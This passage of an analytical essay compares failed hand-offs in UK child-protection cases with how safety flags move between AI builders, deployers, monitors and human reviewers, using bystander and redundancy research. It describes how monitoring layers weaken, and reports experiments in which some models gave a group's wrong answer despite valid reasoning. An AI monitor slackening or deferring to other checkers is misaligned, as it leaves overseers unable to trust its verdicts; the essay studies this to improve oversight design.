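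The gap between remits does not fully excuse Prevent. In June 2019, six months before the first referral, officials had told Prevent staff that an obsession with mass violence could bring someone within the programme even if the person targeted no particular group. Fulford thinks Prevent was the most likely of the three frameworks to deal with the risk, although an imperfect fit. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) quotes a principle published in February 2026 that a referral does not require a clear ideology. The rule is now more explicit, but staff still have to decide whether the programme suits each person.

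Lancashire Constabulary made at least five referrals about AR to the hub between October 2019 and May 2022, and Fulford found that the force regarded its role as complete after each one. The police did not routinely learn what happened next, and they did not record the results of their referrals on their own systems. Officers who heard nothing could assume that someone was working with the family, when knowing that the hub had closed the last referral might have led them to press harder with the next one. National guidance now asks social care to tell referrers what it has decided.

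The third problem was the lack of what Fulford calls a "destination", a person or agency with a duty to make sure that someone quickly assessed the risk to the public and acted on it. Better feedback alone would not have solved this. Hodson often did get answers, but was told that her concerns belonged elsewhere or were not new. When her school asked for a multi-agency assessment of AR's risk after the hockey stick attack, no agency responded.

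The lack of a service to take these cases also affected where people referred them. According to *The Southport Inquiry*, a commentary by the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, it is easier to get a child into Prevent, a counter-terrorism programme, than into the safeguarding system. If so, people will refer some children to Prevent because it is easier to get into, and it will then reject many of those referrals as outside its purpose.

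### The agencies' side

Fulford accepts that everyone involved acted in good faith, and he found a few of the staff outstanding. The agencies also have a serious argument that their staff did what the system required.

The Home Office reviewer found that Prevent officers had mostly kept to the deadlines and policies of the time. Matt Jukes, the head of Counter Terrorism Policing, relied on this finding in the organisation's *Southport attack* (2025), saying that the decisions followed policy in a system built for different risks. He counted at least 15 points of contact between AR and public services, and said that cases like this need "a clear home" and should not pass from organisation to organisation.

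But the same reviewer concluded that Prevent should have sent AR's case to Channel, the multi-agency panel that plans support for people at risk of radicalisation. The policies allowed this, but the officers misjudged the case. The reviewer called the first closure premature, because the police were still examining AR's devices and Prevent had not received his search history from the school. The review was a limited desk exercise, completed within weeks. The reviewer could not interview the officers and never received some of the documents he asked for. Fulford had much fuller evidence and went further, concluding that all three referrals ought to have gone to a panel, given what the counter-terrorism police should have known.

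Lancashire Constabulary defends its "refer-on" model, in which response officers identify a risk and pass it to the hub. Hub staff have more information and more experience with children, and a lead professional should then hold the case and bring the police back in if things change. Patrol officers could hardly supervise hundreds of troubled children. The model is sensible as long as there is a lead professional. In AR's case, no lead professional was responsible for the risk AR posed to others, and the police had no routine way to find that out.

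Even at the hearings, witnesses tended to point to other agencies. The head of the council's early help service asked the inquiry to remember that hers was not the only agency that could have escalated the case. The constabulary quoted her in its closing statement, then listed the opportunities other agencies had missed. Both had a point, since several agencies had missed real opportunities, and this makes diffuse responsibility hard for the agencies themselves to correct.

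The authorities have largely accepted Fulford's diagnosis. Counter Terrorism Policing expressed regret for contributing to a "collective failure". In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), ministers agreed with all 67 of his recommendations and accepted that, because no organisation clearly owned this kind of risk, none was ultimately accountable for it.

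### Five steps in a hand-off

A safe hand-off has five steps. The first layer sends the case, and someone at the next layer receives it, meaning that they have read it. That person or their agency then accepts the case and becomes responsible for what happens next. They act on it and report back to the sender, who can object if the action seems inadequate. Until the next layer accepts the case, the sender should remain responsible for it.

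AR's case broke down at different steps on different occasions:

| Hand-off | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Prevent to a specialist mental health hub, December 2019 | Officers planned a referral. The hub has no record of receiving one. |
| The Acorns School to Presfield High School, March 2022 | The Acorns School sent its full safeguarding record. Presfield did not open it until after the Southport attack. |
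| Forensic service to CAMHS, May 2020 | Two CAMHS staff received the forensic letters. Nobody added them to AR's patient record, so later staff did not see them. |
| Police to the MASH, March 2022 | The hub received the referral, failed to reach AR's mother and closed it. |
| Police to the MASH, October 2019 | Early help accepted the case at a lower level of concern, then took three weeks to try to contact the family. |

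Small failures at each step add up. Suppose each of the first four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 81% of cases would then lead to action after one hand-off, and only about 54% after three in a row. If the sender always heard back when the next layer had acted, and tried once more after hearing nothing, about 97% of cases would get through a single hand-off. The fifth step is valuable because it lets someone who still cares about the result see when the other four have failed.

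This arithmetic assumes that failures are accidents, such as a lost letter or an unopened file. Many of the failures in AR's case were refusals. Asking again does not help much when the next layer has the same reason to refuse. The Acorns School went to Prevent three times and got the same outcome each time. A refused case needs another place to be sent, or a person with the authority to overrule the refusal.

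### Who owns a flag that crosses companies

A company that builds, runs and monitors its own AI model can at least name a risk owner among its staff. But many businesses use a model that another company built, on servers that belong to a third. A flag may then have to pass from one company to another, much as AR's case moved between a school, a council and two police forces.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and a monitor flags that the tool has started to reject nearly everyone over 50. The chain knows the applicants, the company that built the tool knows how it works, and the cloud company that hosts it may see only how heavily the chain uses it. The chain can stop using the tool, the builder can correct it, and the host can cut it off. Because any of them could end the harm, each may assume another is dealing with it.

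The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, settles part of this. It divides most duties between providers, which develop a system and sell it or put it into use under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. Here the builder is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. Ranking job applicants counts as a high-risk use under the Act, so the supermarket must put competent people in charge of overseeing the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the national regulator without undue delay and stop using the tool for the time being. The provider must then investigate together with the supermarket. The provider must normally report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days, or ten if someone has died.

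This is a better arrangement than the one Hodson faced. The supermarket has someone to report to, and it must act on the danger as well as pass on the warning. But there is no formal step where the provider accepts the report, so a provider that sees no problem could leave the supermarket without a clear answer.

If the supermarket builds the ranking tool on another company's general-purpose model, it becomes the provider as well as the deployer. The supermarket is then clearly responsible in law, although it understands the model least. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical help they will get, so much depends on how well the supermarket negotiates. A company that only hosts the tool has no separate role under the Act. Unless it also supplies the tool to customers, its part in handling a flag will mostly depend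 on its contract.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

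The Act is much less help with a flag about a dangerous user. Suppose the man with a grudge against his former manager confides in a travel company's chatbot. An ordinary travel chatbot is not a high-risk system, and his plan is not a fault in it. The travel company may know his name and the builder may have the flagged text, but the Act doesn't require either of them to assess him or tell the other. As in AR's case, the main framework deals with a different danger from the one in the flag.

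There seems to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of a flag that passed between a model's builder, deployer and host without any of them taking responsibility for it. The claim that this would happen in an AI pipeline is therefore an inference from the similarity to child protection cases. The inference is strongest for flags about users, where each company can know part of what happened without having to act on it. Companies seldom publish what became of their flags, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

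## Whether adding checkers makes each one check less

Fulford explained the failures in AR's case by saying that no agency had a duty to manage the danger. A common alternative explanation is that too many agencies were involved, because people feel less responsible for a task when more people share it. If so, adding a second reviewer or another monitor could make an AI pipeline less safe. There is fairly good evidence that each person does less when others are involved, but much weaker evidence that the group as a whole then protects people less well.

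### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. The *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police, although later researchers have questioned this account. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suggested that each neighbour held back partly because others were watching too, whereas commentators had blamed the apathy of city life.

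To test this, Darley and Latané asked students to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. Only one student was real in each session, and the other voices were recordings. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not know what anyone else was doing. They timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

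| Supposed witnesses, including the student | Students | Reported it before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, every student who believed they were the only witness to a seizure reported it within six minutes, but only 62% of those who believed they were one of five witnesses ever did. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided rather than indifferent. A lone witness bears all the responsibility and any blame, while one of five shares both and can assume that somebody else has already gone for help.

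The groups were small, but many later studies point the same way. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled this research in a meta-analysis, and other researchers describe the average effect as small to medium. It also varies with the danger. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer and reported in The Psychologist, participants could help a woman when a man became violent. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. If AI monitoring works the same way, having colleagues would affect reviewers least on the most alarming flags and most on those that look minor.

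Researchers still disagree about what causes the bystander effect. According to *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026), most studies compare only two or three group sizes, which is too few to separate diffuse responsibility from other explanations, such as embarrassment at acting in front of an audience. Some bystanders said afterwards that they had not expected anyone else to step in. The effect even appears when people can take a coupon from a limited supply, which nobody has a responsibility to do.

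### Whether anyone helps at all

A victim needs only one person to help, so five hesitant witnesses might be as useful as one determined witness. Darley and Latané gave a formula for checking this. If each of n witnesses helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the percentages from the table, the formula gives 85% for one witness, 86% for two and 84% for five, so the extra witnesses almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance to help.

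The additional witnesses did not make up for the delay. After 45 seconds, a victim with one witness had about a 50% chance of having received help, compared with no chance for a victim with five.

Real crowds seem to do better. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four stepped in, so most did nothing. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

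PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* lists limits the researchers acknowledge. They counted a calming touch as an intervention and filmed in nightlife districts, where drink may have made people bolder. The study is also correlational, so fights that attract large crowds may differ in other ways from those that don't.

Bystanders in a street can see whether anyone has stepped in, but the students on the intercom could not. Agencies in a child protection case often cannot tell whether another agency has acted, and a reviewer in an AI company may not be able to tell whether a colleague has opened a flag.

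### The volunteer's dilemma

People might also leave a problem to others out of self-interest. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this as a game, which he linked to Darley and Latané's results. N people notice the same danger, and any one of them can end it but loses c by acting. If nobody acts, everyone loses b, which is larger than c. They decide at the same time and cannot consult one another.

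Someone who knew that the others would do nothing would act, because losing c is better than losing b. Someone who knew that another person would act would do nothing. As the players are identical, the natural solution is a probability of acting, p, that leaves nobody with a reason to change once everyone uses it. Acting and waiting must then have the same expected cost. Acting always costs c. Waiting costs b, but only if the other N − 1 people all wait as well:

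c = b × (1 − p)^(N−1)

Rearranging gives each person's probability of acting:

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts if all N people wait, which has this probability:

(1 − p)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose the burden of acting is a fifth as large as the loss, so c/b is 0.2. A person alone always acts. With two people, each acts 80% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is 4%. With five, each acts 33% of the time, and that chance rises to about 13%. With ten it is about 17%, and it never exceeds 20%, however many people join.

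The evidence does not fully support the prediction from Diekmann's game that a larger group is more likely to fail altogether. In the seizure experiment, the chance that someone had helped by the time the voice cut out was about the same for every group size, and in the street conflicts the chance of help rose with the number of bystanders. People who play Diekmann's game in experiments also tend to volunteer more often than its formula predicts.

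Several of the game's assumptions don't hold in a workplace where people have assigned duties, and some of these differences make failure less likely. For example, the game's players are identical, but an employer can name one reviewer as the risk owner and impose a penalty, d, if that reviewer does nothing. If d is greater than c, the risk owner is better off acting whatever anyone else does, so the chance that nobody acts falls to zero in the model, however many colleagues there are. In practice, the risk owner could still be ill or make a mistake.

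Other differences make failure more likely. The loss b is what the decision-maker personally stands to lose, which may be far less than the harm to a child. A hub manager who expects another agency to take the blame has a small b. If c/b is 0.8, the chance that none of five people will act is 76%, and if c is greater than b, nobody acts. The game also assumes that one volunteer is enough. In AR's case, one agency could not have assessed the danger properly without records from several others.

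Diekmann's players have also all noticed the danger. People who check for risks, however, have to search for them, and they may search less hard without ever deciding to ignore a warning.

### Why more guards might mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved quickly to add guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Each new guard might secretly work for the attackers, and one traitor may be enough to defeat the rest. Guards may also try less hard because they expect colleagues to compensate, which Sagan calls "social shirking". Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of his argument.

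Sagan's third reason is that an organisation may take more risks because it feels protected. He thinks this explains the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Managers at the company that made its booster rockets supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the critical joint had a backup seal. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle exploded.

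Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another but showed how much depends on the size of the effect. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried two milder assumptions, in which each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the chances of stopping it are as follows:

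| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each takes off 15% | Each takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In all three versions, each guard becomes less vigilant as the force grows, but security collapses only in Sagan's. Bunn found no public data showing which version is closest to the truth. He doubted that security would collapse, because experienced organisations around the world rely on large guard forces.

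More guards can even make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. Bunn proposed settling the question with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to stage.

Other replies to Sagan were similar. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan's argument exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force that kept growing. In the simulation, infiltrators eventually made it less secure, while shirking mainly wasted money and made the infiltrators more damaging.

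Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when shirking alone would make a system worse. In the model, several people look for the same error, each chooses how careful to be, and all of them suffer if nobody finds it. Adding a colleague makes one person's lapse less likely to matter, so everyone becomes less careful. But if relaxing slightly saves most of the effort, people relax only slightly, and the larger team still finds more errors.

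The two effects can also cancel out. A lone checker might miss 4% of errors, two checkers 20% each, and five checkers about 53% each. All three teams would miss 4% overall, so an employer paying five people would get no more protection than from one. An employer who looked only at the team's results would see no decline and might not realise that the extra staff had added nothing.

### When a second person checks the same work

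Inspection experiments more closely resemble reviewing flags. "Social loafing" means making less effort in a team than one would alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining faults than people who worked alone.

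Cymek and colleagues then replaced the first checker with a robot. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except in a small square moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students examined and for how long. One group worked alone. The other group believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects.

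For the first 240 images, the robot's marks covered every defect. In the last 80, they covered 19 defects and missed five. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five, while those working with the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups examined about 90% of each image, took about the same time, and gave similar answers when asked how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues concluded that the students with the robot had probably looked at the boards less attentively.

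This is only moderate evidence of diffuse responsibility. The students with the robot had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect, and people easily overlook something they have stopped expecting, even when they work alone. The p-value of 0.029 also appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Cymek and colleagues recommended repeating the study with more people.

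An earlier study they describe found even less of an effect. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. They worked equally well in every case, although those with a robot tended to say they had tried less hard.

The second check was still worth having. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects in the whole experiment. If the students left those marks in place and found an average of 3.3 of the other five, each pair caught about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for students working alone. That would leave 1.7 defects missed per pair, about twice the 0.8 they would have missed if the students had looked as carefully behind the robot as they did alone.

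Earlier research that Cymek and colleagues summarise suggests that people loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when their work duplicates someone else's, when their partner performs well and when the task seems unimportant. An employer can change the first of these conditions by recording who made each decision and checking a sample of those decisions.

### Human reviewers, classifiers and AI agents

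In an AI company, a reviewer who rechecks a colleague's decisions has much the same job as the second chemical inspector in these experiments. Someone who samples conversations that the monitor has passed as harmless is like a student searching the unmarked parts of a circuit board. Both might well become less careful if the earlier check is usually right. The experiments support this prediction, but they tested people looking for factory defects, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in an AI company's review queue.

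Most reviewers have a slightly different task, because they look at what the monitor has flagged, which gives them a reason to be alert. They could still slacken if they know someone else will look at the case later. For example, a reviewer with 200 flags to clear might read a long conversation quickly because a senior colleague will see anything serious. The senior colleague might read it quickly too, because a reviewer has already been through it. Trusting a colleague's verdict is a separate problem from making less effort, although the two often occur together.

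This cannot happen with an ordinary classifier, which gives a message the same score whether it is the only check or one of ten. Sagan makes this distinction between organisations and machines, whose backup parts are usually "unaware of each other's existence". Two classifiers may still miss the same cases if their developers trained them on similar examples.

However, the people who run the classifiers can change what they do because of the extra layer. An engineer might put off updating one classifier because two others detect the same thing. A manager might release a riskier AI system because a monitor is in place, much as the Challenger managers relied on the second seal. These are inferences from the other cases.

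AI agents are harder to classify because they can take other checkers into account. A monitor built on a language model might read in its instructions that a person will review its decisions. It doesn't get tired, but its training may have rewarded short answers or penalised false alarms, which would work like the cost c in Diekmann's game. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people leaving problems to others.

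Experimental evidence on this is limited. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) ran 22,500 trials with three models. They gave each model a problem along with a wrong answer that other AI systems had supposedly agreed on. GPT-5.4 got every software problem right when it worked alone, but only 23% when two supposed colleagues endorsed the wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also fell sharply in some tests, to 59% in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such drop, however many colleagues it supposedly had.

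Much of what Shehata and Li call a bystander effect looks more like conformity. In one test with two supposed colleagues, the model's reasoning was valid 68% of the time, yet only 23% of its final answers were correct. In many cases, then, it had reasoned correctly but given the group's answer anyway. In other cases the models seemed to disengage from the task, which is closer to loafing. Shehata and Li accept that their method cannot fully separate the two. They also found that supposed colleagues from the model's own family had a stronger effect than a mixed group, which is a concern for any company that uses copies of one model to check each other.

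*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) includes a version of the 1968 seizure experiment. Its agents are designed to imitate human psychology, so a bystander effect among them would be weak evidence about a monitor designed to catch dangerous behaviour.

A company could test its own monitor more directly by giving the same cases to many copies of the model, telling some that they are the only check and others that they are one of five. No copy would see another's answer. If the copies told they were one of five missed more of the dangerous cases, conformity could not be the reason, because they would have had no answers to copy.

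## When one layer's all-clear reassures the next

A checker who treats an earlier checker's conclusion as settled may add little protection, however hard they work. When several people do this in turn, the file shows several professionals finding no danger, although perhaps only one of them looked for it.

The best-documented English example is the case of Victoria Climbié, a seven-year-old whose great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, brought her from France to London in 1999. Kouao and her boyfriend, Carl Manning, murdered her in February 2000. *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) found that four social services departments, two police child protection teams and two hospitals had known about her.

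### A diagnosis of scabies

On 14 July 1999 Avril Cameron, the daughter of Victoria's childminder, took Victoria to the Central Middlesex Hospital with cuts and bruises. The casualty doctor, Rhys Beynon, thought it strongly possible that someone had injured her deliberately, and called a paediatrician. Ekundayo Ajayi-Obe, the paediatric registrar, examined Victoria thoroughly and marked the injuries on a diagram of the body. She found bloodshot eyes, infected cuts on the fingers, and scars from two days to several weeks or even months old. She strongly suspected abuse and telephoned social services in Brent, the local council.

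At 5.20 that afternoon Michelle Hines, a Brent social worker, and Rachel Dewar, a police constable, agreed to place Victoria under police protection so that Kouao could not take her away. Neither went to see her. Dewar recorded a suspected wounding with intent, the most serious assault other than homicide, and went off duty at seven.

At about eight o'clock Ruby Schwartz, the consultant on call and the hospital's named doctor for child protection, examined Victoria with Kouao present. Schwartz concluded that Victoria had scabies, an itchy skin infestation, and had scratched herself. She accepted that scabies could not explain every mark, but thought the others came from insect bites, play or accidents before Victoria reached England. Ajayi-Obe had gone home by then, and the two doctors never discussed why they disagreed.

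Laming accepted that Victoria probably had scabies, but rejected Schwartz's view that there were no visible signs of abuse alongside it. Most of the marks were on Victoria's back, buttocks and the backs of her legs, where children seldom hurt themselves while playing, and they were too recent to be insect bites from Africa. He relied heavily on what Ajayi-Obe had written that afternoon, so this judgement is less affected by hindsight than most about the case.

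Over the next two days, Schwartz's conclusion lost its qualifications as colleagues passed it on:

| Who | What they wrote or reported |
|---|---|
| Schwartz, after her examination | Victoria had scabies, and the marks it did not explain were not signs of physical abuse. |
| Anita Modi, the registrar who wrote up the examination | There were "no child protection concerns". |
| Charlotte Dempster, a temporary doctor, in a letter to Brent | The scratch marks were "all due to scabies" and this was "no longer a child protection issue". |
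| Hines, by telephone to Dewar | The injuries were no longer thought to be deliberate. |
| Dewar, in the crime record | "No crime". |
| Hines's manager, in her closing note | The marks were eczema. |

Schwartz told the inquiry that she had still been worried about "other forms" of abuse, and that it was a disaster that the notes did not mention this. Laming doubted that her concerns had been so pressing at the time. Either way, Dempster could not have known about them. She was working a single shift, was alone on the ward that morning, and based her letter on Modi's note and what colleagues had told her.

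Hines knew that Victoria had bruises on her feet, arms, legs and buttocks, and that scabies was a skin disease. She accepted the scabies diagnosis because Schwartz was a respected consultant, and told the inquiry, "I did not feel I could have disputed that." Dewar had recorded the same bruises the night before, but at 10.40am on 15 July she lifted the police protection and cancelled the photographs she had requested. When the inquiry's lawyer asked whether she would have accepted scabies as the explanation for a broken arm, she said of course not, so she was prepared to question a doctor, but only about an obviously impossible diagnosis.

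The doctors were relying on social services in turn. Schwartz did not speak to Victoria alone, partly because she expected social workers to carry out a full investigation and did not want to compromise their interview. According to Community Care, a magazine for social workers, she also assumed they would look into Victoria's schooling and childminding. But Brent had dropped its investigation because of Schwartz's diagnosis. No social worker or police officer saw Victoria at the hospital before she left.

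### The same diagnosis at a second hospital

On 24 July Kouao took Victoria to another hospital, the North Middlesex, with scalds on her head. Kouao said Victoria had poured hot water over herself to relieve the itching from scabies. The doctors found this odd and suspected abuse. One of them had a vague idea that the Central Middlesex had recently treated Victoria, but she did not ask for its notes, and nobody at the North Middlesex ever saw them.

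Victoria stayed for two weeks. Mary Rossiter, the hospital's named doctor for child protection, thought a loop of wire might have caused some of the marks on Victoria's body. Several nurses told the inquiry that they had seen what looked like bites or the imprint of a belt buckle, but had not written this down at the time. Laming relied mainly on the written records because he knew Victoria's death might have coloured the nurses' memories.

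No doctor at the North Middlesex gave Victoria a full examination. Most assumed that a colleague had already done one or would do one later. Her discharge depended on a similar assumption. On 6 August a junior doctor wrote that she could go home, if it was safe, after a visit by the police and social services. Two nurses believed this visit had taken place and let Kouao collect her, but nobody had been to the home.

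Rossiter was alarmed to learn that Victoria had gone. She wrote to Petra Kitchman, a child protection adviser at Haringey, the council now responsible for the case, and later sent her a summary that mentioned the possible wire marks. Kitchman replied in October. She had discussed the case with Victoria's social worker, who told her that Schwartz had already investigated the marks and confirmed that they were due to scabies.

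Schwartz had examined Victoria ten days before the North Middlesex admitted her, so she could not have ruled out injuries inflicted after her examination. Rossiter saw the mistake and wrote "we disagreed" beside the paragraph, but she did not tell Kitchman. Rossiter told the inquiry that she had run "out of steam". Haringey closed the case on 25 February 2000, the day Victoria died. The pathologist found 128 separate injuries.

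The scabies diagnosis was only one of many failures. Haringey had its own referral and almost seven months after the discharge to discover what was happening, and Laming blamed its managers more than its front-line staff. But the diagnosis repeatedly gave people a reason to stop asking questions, and two of them, Hines and Dewar, did not begin their own enquiries because of it.

### Two weeks in April 2020

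The first reassuring judgement can come from a non-expert. In the case of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes, a six-year-old in Solihull, near Birmingham, it came from a police officer who was looking for somebody else.

Arthur had lived with his father, Thomas Hughes, since 2019, when his mother was arrested for killing her partner. That year a social worker in Birmingham assessed Hughes as a "protective factor" for his son and closed the case. When the country went into lockdown on 23 March 2020, Hughes and Arthur moved in with Hughes's new partner, Emma Tustin, and Arthur stopped going to school. Three weeks later the couple argued, and Hughes took Arthur to stay with the boy's paternal grandparents.

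Swindon Safeguarding Partnership's *Arthur’s Story* and Community Care's summary of the national review describe what happened next:

| Date in April | New information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Hughes reported Tustin missing. An officer searching for her saw Arthur at his grandparents' house. | The officer thought that Arthur looked healthy and that Hughes was a caring father. |
| 16 | Arthur returned to Tustin's home. That evening his grandmother reported bruises on his back to the council's emergency team, which asked the police to visit. | The police declined, because the officer had seen Arthur safe and well the day before. |
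| 17 | Social workers visited and saw a scratch and a faded bruise. Hughes and Tustin blamed a fight between Arthur and Tustin's son. | The social workers found no safeguarding concerns. |
| 18 and 20 | Arthur's uncle and his other grandmother told the police about bruises that the family had photographed. | The police said that social care was handling the case. They did not pass on the photographs they had received. |
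| 24 | The second grandmother sent the photographs to the hub. They showed worse bruising than the social workers had recorded. | A manager decided that the injuries could fit a play fight and that no further investigation was needed. |
| 27 | Hughes turned down an offer of support for Arthur. | Social care closed the case. |

No professional saw Arthur again until 16 June, when an ambulance crew answered an emergency call from Tustin's home. He died the next day from a head injury that Tustin had inflicted. A court convicted her of murder and Hughes of manslaughter.

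The officer's impression on 15 April was reasonable evidence of how Arthur seemed that day but poor evidence about the bruises his grandmother reported a day later, because the officer had been looking for a missing woman and had no reason to check a child for injuries. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel considered the grandmother's report new information and thought a visit that evening should have found the bruising.

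The police and social care then reassured each other. The hub considered the officer's observations when deciding how to respond to the grandmother. It told neither her nor the police what the social workers had concluded after their visit. When more relatives called, the police knew only that social care was involved, and took that as a reason to leave the matter alone.

The photographs were the best chance to break this circle. According to the Panel, the social workers had probably not seen the bruising in the photographs. Their visit was therefore not evidence that the injuries were harmless. A health professional might have been able to say whether a play fight could explain them. Instead, the manager interpreted the photographs in light of the couple's account and the belief that the children were safe and well.

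The Panel's *National review into the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson* (2022) identified the lack of a strategy discussion about Arthur as a critical failure. Local guidance already required a joint investigation of suspicious injuries, so this judgement does not depend on hindsight. It is less certain that a meeting would have saved Arthur, because Hughes and Tustin were lying to the professionals, and people who have all heard the same false account can meet and still believe it. In AR's case, the agencies held two strategy meetings after the hockey stick attack and still left nobody responsible for managing the danger he posed.

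### What inspectors found in Solihull

After the trial, ministers ordered four inspectorates to examine child protection in Solihull. Professional Social Work's *Multi-agency weaknesses identified by inspectors in wake of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes tragedy* (2022) reports that every partner agency had given the hub too few resources. In a "significant minority" of cases, hub staff were over-optimistic and lacked curiosity when making decisions. People often had to contact the hub again about the same child while the risk increased. The inspectors also found that some agencies were not invited to child protection meetings.

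A significant number of children faced "unassessed and unknown risk" because initial assessments took too long. Community Care notes that a shortage of social workers was part of the reason. Nick Page, the council's chief executive, quoted an adviser who compared the job to doing a jigsaw with missing pieces while doing perhaps 15 or 20 others.

Someone with that many cases has a practical reason to accept an earlier all-clear, because checking it would take time from another child. So overwork could make staff more optimistic as well as slower. The inspectors found both problems in the same hub, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

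The inspection took place well over a year after Arthur died, so it cannot show how busy the people who dealt with him were. But unlike a case review, it covered the hub's wider work. The inspectors found over-optimism in decisions about other children too, which makes it less likely that the response to Arthur was a one-off.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two people check the same cases and each misses 20% of the dangerous ones. A case gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous cases. But if the cases that one person misses are also the ones the other tends to miss, their misses are correlated and the second check adds less. When both have the same miss rate m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the formula is:

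P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fall on the same cases. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the share of dangerous cases that both people miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of 100 dangerous cases, the first person misses 20, and the second catches only eight of those. An independent colleague would catch 16, so a manager who assumed independence would expect both people to miss four cases instead of 12.

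A correlation of 0.5 could arise in at least two ways. One is that the second checker copies the first one's verdict half the time and judges the other half independently. Of the 20 cases the first checker missed, the second would then copy the verdict on ten and examine the other ten, missing two of those, which again makes 12 missed by both.

The checkers could also miss the same 12 cases without communicating. Suppose a third of the dangerous cases are hard, and each checker misses 60% of the hard cases and none of the others. Each then misses 20% of the dangerous cases overall. Both miss 36% of the hard cases, which is 12% of all the dangerous cases.

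Hines and Dewar copied a conclusion without examining Victoria. The social workers who visited Arthur did examine him, but they and the manager who later saw the photographs relied on the same explanation from the same two adults. The distinction matters because hiding the first verdict from the second checker prevents copying but does not make a hard case easier to judge.

The formula also holds only if either person can raise the alarm and nobody can cancel it. At the Central Middlesex, two doctors suspected abuse and a third overruled them. If the last checker can overrule the earlier ones, the system misses every case that person misses, however good the earlier checks were.

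A reviewer who sees only what a monitor has flagged is in a similar position, because they can dismiss a correct flag but cannot catch a case the monitor let through. If each misses 20% of dangerous cases independently, both catch only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the company misses the other 36%. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses would reduce the company's misses to 28%, because the reviewer would recognise more of the cases the monitor had flagged. Correlated misses are a problem when a company relies on the second check to find what the first overlooked, for instance by running two monitors side by side or having staff sample conversations that a monitor has passed.

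### Reviewers who see an automated verdict

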